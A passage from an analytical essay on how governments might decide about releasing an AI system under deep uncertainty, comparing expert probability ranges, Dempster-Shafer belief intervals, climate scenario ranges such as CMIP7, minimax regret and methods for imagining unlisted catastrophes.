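This is correct as long as she only publishes the range. But a government that applies maxmin to it will disregard every probability above 55%, and the lack of higher answers from the panel doesn't justify that on its own. The government also has to assume that the panel's answers cover the probabilities worth planning for, and how reasonable that is depends on who was on the panel.

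If the analyst had invited only the sceptics, whose answers go up to 2%, the worst expected cost of release would be 1, equal to the cost of delay. The sceptic at 2% had started at 3%, and at that figure the government would have delayed. Without that sceptic, the top of the range would be 1.1% and the government would release. If the analyst had invited only the concerned group, the lowest answer would be 2.4%. Release would then cost at least 1.2 under every prior in the set, and the government would delay even under the unanimity rule, which often leaves the choice unsettled. In each case the analyst could truthfully say that she had only reported her experts' answers.

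She could also have predicted the result, because researchers have published typical answers for all of these groups. Anyone who invites superforecasters today knows that their range will be lower than the range from people at the February 2026 meeting. If she prefers superforecasters because of their record, she is judging that their numbers are more likely to be close to the truth. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence for that record comes from questions about the next two years, so she is also judging that the skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

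The defender's best answer is that an analyst can choose the panel by a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI risk, as Grace and colleagues did with their six venues. But their rule produced a range from 0% to 100%. To get a usable set, the analyst would have to trim it, for example to the middle 90% of answers, which runs from 0% to 70%. If she does this because she thinks people who answer above 70% are probably wrong, she is making a judgment about likelihood. If she does it because cutting 5% at each end is a common convention, readers can infer little about her beliefs from the 70% figure.

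The analyst could also choose the panel for reasons unrelated to accuracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for Saeri and colleagues' study, lists corporate risk practitioners, staff of national AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers among the experts. A government might want a similar mix so that no important group could complain of being left out. The range would then include each group's answers, even if she thought that group was badly mistaken about AI.

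## Belief and plausibility intervals for AI risk

A range of expert estimates reflects each expert's best guess but not how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, in May 2026.

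The answers give an interval that a government could use as an ambiguity set. For two hypothetical experts in the brief, the upper bound of that interval can range from 4% to 100%, depending on how an analyst interprets and combines their answers.

### The die with three unseen faces

Lohn begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How sure can you be that the next roll will show a star?

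Belief, in Lohn's sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose one face of a six-sided die definitely has a star, two are definitely blank, and the other three are unknown. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three unknown faces.

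Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn gets a single probability by dividing C by C + N, which gives 1/3 for the die. This assumes the unseen faces are starred in the same proportion as the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen face was equally likely to be starred or blank would say 1/6 plus half of 3/6, or about 42%.

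For the die, the interval from 1/6 to 4/6 is an ordinary ambiguity set, because the die must have between one and four stars. It is also the range of an unrestricted contaminated prior with a reference probability of 1/3 and ε = 1/2. The same holds for any triplet about a yes-or-no event, with ε = I and a reference probability of C/(C + N). The triplet for AI is harder to fill in because there are no faces to count.

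### Two experts and the unexplained remainder

Suppose expert A is 15% confident in a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

Lohn's courtroom example shows how the other 85% in an expert's 15% estimate of catastrophe might represent ignorance rather than evidence of safety. Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but the other 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right. If the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% work the same way, their triplets (support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, ignorance) are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. But if the experts are answering an ordinary survey question about probability, "15%" normally implies an 85% chance of no catastrophe, and the triplets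 are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

To combine two triplets, the analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other and sorts the products:

- For catastrophe: C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂
- Against catastrophe: N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂
- Ignorance: I₁I₂
- Conflict: C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

If the mass each expert does not assign to catastrophe is treated as ignorance, the combined support for catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and there is no conflict. The interval therefore runs from 0.32 to 1. Belief is higher than either expert's figure because both experts add support for catastrophe and neither offers evidence against it.

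If each expert assigns all the remaining mass to no catastrophe, combining their judgments gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe, and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the mass on catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. No mass is left on ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.32.

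The figure of 0.32 is thus the bottom of the interval under one reading of the experts and the top under another.

The result of 0.042 is also lower than both experts' estimates. Lohn explains that each expert independently provides evidence against a catastrophe, and notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. This holds if the starting probability is 50%, because an estimate of 15% then counts as evidence against a catastrophe. But if both experts started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 81%. An analyst who applies Dempster's rule to these triplets therefore assumes that 50% is the neutral point, which is a strange assumption about a catastrophe that has never happened.

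### Reliability and independence

Lohn's intermediate case treats each expert as only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Combining them gives 0.0762 for catastrophe (0.0027 + 0.0315 + 0.042), 0.49 for ignorance and 0.0261 for conflict. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.0762/0.9739, or 0.078, and a Plausibility of 0.5662/0.9739, or 0.58. Yager's rule gives almost the same interval, 0.076 to 0.59, because there is little conflict.

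The 30% is an illustration, and the interval depends heavily on it. With the same two experts and Dempster's rule:

| Reliability of each expert | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.032 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.073 | 0.086 |
| 100% | 0.042 | 0.042 |

A government using the maxmin rule looks only at Plausibility, so the less it trusts its experts, the more it fears a catastrophe. This makes sense if the experts are the only reason for thinking that AI is safe, but much less sense if they are the only reason for worrying about it. With no evidence at all, the triplet for any event is [0, 0, 1] and its Plausibility is 1, whether the event is a catastrophe caused by releasing an AI system or one that the system would have prevented. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action".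 Such numbers are a reason to find out more, but they do not by themselves favour delaying release.

Both rules also assume that the experts are independent. Dempster (2010), in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective*, explains this as "noninterference", meaning that accepting one source's assessment doesn't change the assessments from the others. Experts who have adjusted their forecasts to match one another's violate this assumption.

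Treating experts as independent when they share evidence can greatly overstate Belief. If ten experts each assign 0.15 to catastrophe and leave the remaining 0.85 uncommitted, Dempster's rule, which assumes independent evidence, gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. If all ten took their view from the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, and Belief should stay at 0.15.

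Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This method raises each expert's numbers to a power, which is one half for two equally weighted experts, and multiplies the results. The 30% reliable experts then have a joint triplet of about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], and the interval runs from 0.052 to 0.75 instead of from 0.078 to 0.58. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes another rule for cases where independence is doubtful. Whichever rule the analyst uses, she has to judge how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which the experts themselves may not know.

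### Probabilities under another name?

The subtitle of Lohn's brief refers to quantifying uncertainty "without probability", but Arthur Dempster, whose 1960s papers introduced the method, calls the three numbers in a triplet "personal probabilities", including a new one for "don't know". He also applies them to betting: if the support for a claim is p, you may offer 100p euros for the chance to win 100, provided that your opponent has the same evidence.

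Glenn Shafer turned Dempster's work into a general theory of evidence in 1976. In his standard example, Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer calls the probabilities of her being reliable or unreliable "full-fledged probabilities", but they concern Betty, and he needs no probability that trees fall on cars. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, finds that throughout Shafer's main examples, the degrees of belief about the question of interest come from a probability model for an auxiliary question.

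The inputs are probabilities that an expert is reliable, not probabilities of catastrophe. An analyst who rates an expert 30% reliable is giving a 30% probability that the expert's assessment can be trusted. This helps when she knows more about the source than about the event, as Shafer does with Betty. It helps less with AI catastrophe, because no expert has a track record of forecasting such events. The analyst has to infer reliability from other evidence, such as the expert's shorter-term forecasts or the quality of their arguments.

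Lohn calls both probability and Belief "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and says that policymakers should be sceptical of either. Belief could be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if judging an expert is easier than judging the expert's claim. For Lohn, the main purpose of Belief is to communicate risk better, and accuracy is secondary.

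### When the interval is not a bound

An analyst who uses Belief and Plausibility as the bounds of an ambiguity set assumes that the probability of catastrophe lies between them. Lohn warns that this assumption is not always appropriate, especially after combining conflicting evidence. Shafer chose the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from bounds on probabilities.

Lohn also acknowledges that combination rules can give paradoxical results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that an AI system will cause a catastrophe by escaping human control and assigns 1% to a catastrophe through misuse. Another is 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe and also assigns 1% to misuse. They agree only on misuse, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the rest as conflict, so the combined Belief in a catastrophe through misuse is 1. Yager's rule gives it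 a Belief of 0.0001 and treats the rest as ignorance, so its Plausibility is still 1.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the best-known case against the method in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. In his example, an engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that she can prove it.

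Pearl argues that the width of the interval between Belief and Plausibility does not measure ignorance, using a puzzle about three prisoners. One of them will be executed, and each has a 1/3 chance. Prisoner A persuades the guard to name one of the other two who will be released. If A is the one to be executed, the guard can name either of them, and nobody knows how he would choose. After he names one, A's chance of execution could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Yet Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the interval has zero width even though nobody knows how the guard would choose.

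Shafer replies that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the prisoners example, because the rule requires information to arrive without systematic bias and the guard never names A. An AI company that published only the tests its system had passed would violate the same condition. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asks for a precise test that would rule out the prisoners example without also ruling out most practical uses of the rule. Shafer's reply seems right about the prisoners, but an analyst who combines expert opinions on AI can rarely check that they reached her without bias.

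Pearl's other main example does not depend on Dempster's way of discarding conflict. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter tosses a coin to guess which, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Before Paul learns anything, his Belief that he will win is 0, since neither result of the toss guarantees it. His Belief rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. A person who acted on Belief might pay to find out which it is, even though the answer can't matter. A government that relied on Belief could similarly pay for a study that would change its Belief in the same way whatever the result.

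### What Pearl grants, and what the triplet adds

Lohn quotes Pearl as agreeing that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl adds in his next sentence that the available ways of combining evidence for a decision cannot use that richness. The language is still useful for describing evidence. He observes that someone who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in B. A triplet of [0.2, 0, 0.8] records that meaning directly, while a probability of 20% would make most listeners think that B is probably false.

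Pearl would then convert the triplet into a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one claim over another, and apply it to a prior. If an expert's evidence supports a claim to degree p and the rest is left to ignorance, it multiplies the odds of the claim by 1/(1 − p). For the two experts at 15% and 20%, the combined factor is 1/0.85 × 1/0.8, or about 1.47. This raises a prior of 1% to only about 1.5%, although the combined Belief was 0.32. If each expert is instead treated as 30% reliable, and the remaining 85% and 80% of their estimates count as evidence against the claim, the same prior falls to about 0.6%.

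This conversion requires a prior, and many people use belief functions to avoid choosing one. Shafer replied to Pearl that a convincing direct probability sometimes does not exist. But a government that has to choose between release and delay needs a way to turn evidence into a decision. If it applies maxmin to the interval from 0.32 to 1, it plans as if catastrophe were certain, based on two experts who were only 15% and 20% confident.

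The triplet is more useful for finding out why experts disagree. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, despite initial medians of 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree that there is very little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn doubts that the participants thought this, since their arguments suggest that the concerned group also saw more evidence for catastrophe. Nobody asked them the extra questions needed to work out their triplets, so their forecasts don't show whether the two groups' Beliefs differed.

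The answers would matter for policy. A forecast of 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no ignorance for further research to remove, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means the expert has hardly any evidence either way. In the second case, a government might reasonably pay for safety tests before deciding on the release, but it could not identify that case from a single probability.

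## Scenario ranges in climate science and AI forecasting

An expert who fills in one of Lohn's triplets has to say how strong the evidence is, while someone who creates a scenario range need not give any number. Other researchers work out what would happen in each scenario, and readers decide for themselves how likely each one is.

Climate scientists have used scenario ranges without probabilities for more than 25 years, and forecasters of AI progress now use scenarios too. The climate case is useful because the scientists have explained why they give no probabilities, and because in 2026 they cut the emissions at the top of their range by more than half.

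### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines about how the world might change. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes all 40 as "equally valid" and assigns no probabilities to them.

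Schneider (2001) objected in the *Nature* article *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that we have to assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later summarised his side of the argument as holding that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

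Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Their side holds that the models, their input values and the interactions between them are unknown or contested, so a probability that an expert supplies on request may misrepresent the uncertainty.

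Schneider was right about what users would do. In the same month as the reply, climate modellers who needed probabilities for their warming projections assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. Equal weighting gives different probabilities depending on whether one weights scenarios, groups or families equally, so it is not a neutral reading of "equally valid". The 40 scenarios belong to four families, one of which has three groups, including a fossil-intensive one. If each of the six groups gets the same weight, the fossil-intensive group has a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. If each family gets the same weight and the large family's share is divided equally among its three groups, the figure is 1/12, or about 8%.

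Investors still want probabilities. *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, from the French business school EDHEC, argues that scenarios without probabilities make it hard to value assets. EDHEC estimates the probabilities in two ways. One method assumes as little as possible beyond essential constraints, and the other starts from the carbon prices that economists recommend and adjusts them for what governments have done. Both give a median warming of about 2.7°C in 2100.

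Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, gave a fuller defence of doing without agreed probabilities. In the usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and analysts then use them to rank policies. Lempert and colleagues would instead have analysts start with a policy, test it against many plausible futures, and look for those in which it does badly. Analysts would consider probabilities last, by working out how likely those bad futures would have to be for another policy to become the better choice.

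For the release of an AI system, this means the government doesn't need to agree on whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%, only to know that delay is better above 2%. This answers part of Schneider's objection, since it is easier to say which side of 2% a probability falls on than to give the probability itself. The threshold helps less when experts disagree about which side that is, as the participants in the 2023 study did.

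Lempert and colleagues concede that their method still involves subjective judgment, because the analyst has to choose the models and the range of inputs, and she can't consider every plausible one except in the simplest problems. A critical reviewer should therefore ask which plausible models and values she has neglected. Lempert and colleagues do think the method gives the analyst better incentives. If her job is to predict, she seems to do it best by reducing the uncertainty as much as possible, so she may understate it, whereas looking for a policy's weaknesses gives her a reason to consider more futures.

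That seems right, but it only gives an analyst an incentive to widen the range by adding futures. She also needs a reason to stop, and Lempert and colleagues offer no rule for when to do so.

The full text of the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* discusses futures in which trade wars or ethnic conflict bring the world economy close to collapse, but does not analyse them. Emissions might be low in such a world, according to the report, but people would have more immediate problems. The report leaves these futures out because climate policy would hardly matter there, not because they were thought improbable.

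### The range drawn in 2026

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups run a common set of emissions scenarios through their models for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The sixth round included SSP5-8.5. SSP5 is a storyline of growth based on fossil fuels, and 8.5 is the strength of the resulting heating effect in watts per square metre. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven new scenarios for the next round, which will feed into the IPCC's next assessment. They describe the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 as "implausible".

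The team released the emissions data on 1 September 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so differences in warming come only from differences in emissions.

| | Old range | New range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scenario | SSP5-8.5 | High |
| CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | about 126 | 55 |
| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 |
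| Median warming in 2100 | 4.6–4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Lowest scenario | SSP1-1.9 | Very Low |
| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 110 | 310 |
| Median warming in 2100 | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |

In April, before the final data were ready, Van Vuuren and colleagues had expected the top of the scenario range to reach almost 3.5°C. The change at the bottom of the range looks small in 2100 but is larger before then, because warming in the Very Low scenario peaks at about 1.8°C in mid-century and then falls.

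The new range does not rule out 4°C of warming, because scientists are also unsure how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Hausfather's 5–95% range for the High scenario, which includes this uncertainty, runs from 2.6°C to 4.4°C. Even in the Medium scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Climate scientists are therefore willing to give probabilities for how much warming follows from a scenario, though they decline to give them for the scenarios themselves.

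### Can a range be cut without judging likelihood?

Van Vuuren and colleagues call the old upper bound implausible because of changes in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. Emitting 126 billion tonnes a year is still possible, because governments could repeal their climate policies and return to coal. The evidence seems to count against this future only by making it less likely.

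Their definition of a plausible scenario, as one with "a non-negligible likelihood of occurring", confirms this. Calling an emission level implausible therefore means that its likelihood is negligible. The judgment has to be about emissions at least that high, because the world has almost no chance of following any particular path exactly. They add that plausibility is a subjective judgment and that some futures may lie outside their range.

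Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities. They think other researchers' probabilistic projections of emissions depend on choices and judgments that the field does not widely share. They require only that every scenario be plausible, with the High scenario "as high as plausible" and the Very Low one as low as plausible. They therefore expect the outer scenarios to be less likely than the middle ones.

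So the team has ranked the scenarios roughly by likelihood and put one group of futures below a threshold, but has not said what the threshold is. A reader who learns that 126 billion tonnes is implausible can't tell whether the team thinks its chance is below 5% or below 0.1%. A city planning a sea wall might reasonably ignore a 0.1% chance of the old top scenario but pay to guard against a 4% chance.

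The low end of the range is different because its old path, SSP1-1.9, has already failed to happen. It assumed that global emissions would start to fall rapidly in 2020, and they didn't. The path is inconsistent with what Gilboa and Marinacci call "objectively available information," so an analyst can exclude it without judging its likelihood. But to decide how low the new path could go, the team still had to judge how quickly the world could cut emissions and build machines or plant forests to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

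The evidence against 126 billion tonnes also doesn't show that the top of the range should be 55 billion. SSP3-7.0, another old scenario, has total emissions of about 5,140 billion tonnes from 2024 to 2100 and 3.7°C of warming, so it too now lies above the range. Someone could accept everything the team believes about coal and solar power and still want to keep SSP3-7.0 as a precaution.

The High scenario is also plausible only if climate change does not damage economies, which the team that developed it does not believe. All seven scenarios leave out this damage because other researchers will use them to estimate it, and would count it twice if it were already included. But the team acknowledges that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. A world that warms by 3.3°C might be too poor to keep emitting as much as the High scenario requires.

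The evidence explains only part of the change in the bound. Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the path that current policies imply, which is about 1.7°C lower in 2100. He attributes roughly 0.7°C of this gap to real progress in reducing emissions, and the rest to the old baseline, which "was never particularly likely". That baseline was meant as a worst case, but many people took it for a forecast.

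The purpose of the top scenario changed as well. The old set included baselines that showed a world without any climate policy. Researchers could compare other scenarios with such a baseline even if nobody thought it would happen. The new High scenario shows a world that has climate policies and abandons them. Part of the fall in the top of the range, from about 4.7°C to 3.3°C, comes from this change in purpose, so growing optimism among scientists doesn't explain all of it.

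It is hard to infer probabilities from a scenario range because its bounds may not move when the probabilities change. For three rounds, the highest scenario produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in Hausfather's model. The chance of such a future presumably changed a good deal over those two decades as solar panels and batteries became cheap, but the top of the range barely moved until it fell by more than a degree all at once.

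### Climate policy that minimises regret

A scenario range affects policy only when someone applies a decision rule to it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across all the futures considered is smallest. Like maxmin, it needs no probabilities, but it compares each policy with the best achievable result in each future, whereas maxmin ranks policies only by their worst outcomes.

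The choice can depend heavily on which futures are on the list. In this example, the numbers are invented and each entry is a cost.

| Future | Slow cuts | Moderate cuts | Fast cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Severe | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Extreme | 50 | 25 | 9 |

Slow cuts are best in the mild future, and fast cuts are best in the other two. The largest regret is 41 for slow cuts (50 − 9), 16 for moderate cuts (25 − 9) and 5 for fast cuts (6 − 1), so the rule selects fast cuts. Without the extreme future, the largest regrets are 13, 3 and 5, respectively, so the rule selects moderate cuts, even though nobody has learned anything new about the other two futures.

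Rennels and colleagues build 100 futures by combining published models:

- five storylines for population, economic growth and emissions (SSP1 to SSP5), each without climate policy
- two climate models
- two models of the cost of cutting emissions, which differ on whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits in 2050 or only in 2100
- five models of the economic damage from warming

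They find the best path of emission cuts for each of the 100 futures, then test every path in every future. The path that performs best eliminates net CO2 emissions by 2050, and peak warming under it averages 2.2°C across the futures. If they instead treat all the futures as equally likely and maximise average welfare, the recommended path reaches net zero almost thirty years later.

Fast cuts perform best because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets come from futures in which warming slows economic growth and the losses build up year after year, an effect that only one of the five damage models includes. Rennels and colleagues describe fast cuts as a precaution against high emissions combined with high damages.

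They find that the result holds under a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future generations. The policy with the lowest average regret, rather than the lowest maximum regret, also reaches zero emissions in 2050. But they use the same 100 futures in every test, and they suggest that refining the set of plausible socioeconomic futures and damage models would probably change the results most.

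The obvious test would be to remove SSP5, the storyline behind SSP5-8.5, given what Van Vuuren and colleagues say about its emissions. Rennels and colleagues have good reason to use scenarios without climate policy, because they add the policies themselves, but a baseline in which coal use booms even without climate policy is less believable now that renewable energy is cheap. Removing SSP5 might make the recommended policy less strict, as in the invented example, or change little if the damage model matters more. We can't tell which from the published results.

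A second problem concerns the check with average regret. A policy's average regret is the average welfare of the best policies in each future, minus the policy's own average welfare. The first term is the same for every policy, so when every future has a weight of 1%, the policy with the lowest average regret is also the one with the highest average welfare. Maximizing average welfare also produced the policy with the later date, so an aversion to regret can't explain the gap of almost thirty years between the two policies. The gap may arise because one of them had to be among the 100 candidates and the other did not. Until someone explains it, we should be careful about how much of the 2050 date we attribute to caution.

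The criteria for including futures in the list also have little to do with likelihood. Rennels and colleagues took modules from peer-reviewed work that fitted their framework with few changes, so they excluded unpublished or incompatible modules, however probable. They would have liked more models of the cost of cutting emissions, but few were available.

Rennels and colleagues rely on a judgment of plausibility in one place, where they limit the benefits of warming within a single future. In the model where warming affects growth, cold countries gain so much over several centuries that the benefits for some, such as Mongolia and Finland, reach thousands of times their normal output. Rennels and colleagues call such values unreasonable and cap the gains at 500% of baseline output. Earlier researchers had used a cap of 100%.

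### Slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a range for AI progress up to 2030 that runs from a plateau to rapid acceleration. A plateau is a natural lower bound because AI systems are unlikely to get worse, but there is no natural upper bound, so an author has to decide how fast is too fast to include.

The scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys have a higher floor. The panel's separate catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress are based on these scenarios, which describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same time.

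In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human programmer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies in between.

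When the institute published its first results in late 2025, critics complained that the scenarios left no room for a forecaster who expected almost no progress. A co-author replied that panelists choose the scenario that *best matches* what they expect, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The co-author added that some people had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

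On this reading, the three scenarios have no outer bounds. Each is an example that stands for a region, and together the regions cover every possible future, but this makes forecasts for "slow progress" harder to interpret. A panelist who estimates the risk of catastrophe under slow progress may be thinking of the coffee-making robots or of a complete plateau, which may carry different risks.

A second dispute concerned the numbers attached to the scenarios. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although it had not asked how likely each scenario was.

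Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might think her 90% likely to win the election. The same applies to the panel. Suppose an expert answers 23%, and means by it the average share that she expects. She could have any of these views:

| What the expert believes | Average share for "rapid" | Chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" |
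|---|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of the panel will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| 23% chance that everyone will choose it, otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| 45% chance that 51% will choose it, otherwise nobody will | 23% | 45% |

The share equals the chance that the scenario clearly comes true only in the second case. In the first, the expert is certain that people will disagree about 2030 and that most will not call it rapid. The experts also may not all have given an average. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 49% chance that nobody will could answer 51%, which is the average, or 100%, which is the most likely result.

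The author who replied defended the original wording, arguing that asking people to predict what a group will say is an established way to reward good forecasts on questions with no clear answer, and that it draws on the wisdom of crowds. The author also argued that the results can be read as the probability that a scenario best matches reality. This is partly right, since the average share an expert expects a scenario to receive is her probability that a panelist picked at random will choose it. But that probability concerns a panelist's opinion, and it matches a probability about AI only if the panelists will agree on what happened.

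By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, and the episode supports Schneider. Readers want to know how likely scenarios are, and a percentage that measures something else can easily be mistaken for a probability, even in a report by forecasting specialists.

The correction does not affect a government that follows maxmin, because the rule does not use the shares. They would matter if the government wanted to remove the rapid scenario from its list. It would then need to know how likely rapid progress is, which the survey question does not measure.

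### Harms that nobody has listed

All these ranges contain only futures that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. It argues that this last group is a much bigger problem for advanced AI than for most other risks. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but she knows what liver damage is and how to test for it. With AI, we can't list all the events whose probabilities we want to know.

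They warn in particular against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

In the basic insurance model they start from, catastrophes of each type arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate times the average loss, added up over all types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst knows of three types, each with a rate of 0.2% a year and an average loss of $1 trillion. Her estimate is 3 × 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $6 billion a year. If there is a fourth type that is just as frequent and ten times as costly, the true figure is $26 billion. More data on the first three types would not correct the $20 billion underestimate.

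Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the unimagined group by writing stories. One team invents a catastrophe in detail, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The results go to decision-makers, and the first team writes another story. The proposal is modelled on an American government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. One year's scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning.

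The detail helps insurers estimate the loss, because they can check which buildings they cover near that corner, but it does not help them estimate the probability. The chance of that exact attack is practically zero, while the chance of some radioactive bomb in some American city is not. The underwriters must decide which other events the story stands for, and Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story's detail matters for judging its likelihood and severity. LEAP's panelists face the same problem in deciding what else "slow progress" covers.

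Unlike an ordinary scenario range, this method also depends on probabilities. Under maxmin, a single story in which release ends in catastrophe would make the government delay, so more inventive writers would make it more cautious. Carpenter and colleagues avoid this by having underwriters who are independent of the writers judge each story. They expect this to temper both excessive pessimism and complacency, since an implausible story will receive little weight. Because these stories are so easy to produce, someone has to guess which outcomes are most likely, although Grubler and Nakicenovic wanted researchers to explore every outcome without doing so.

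Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate the problem. In 2000, the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* similarly described its own omissions due to lack of knowledge as in principle impossible to quantify or remove.

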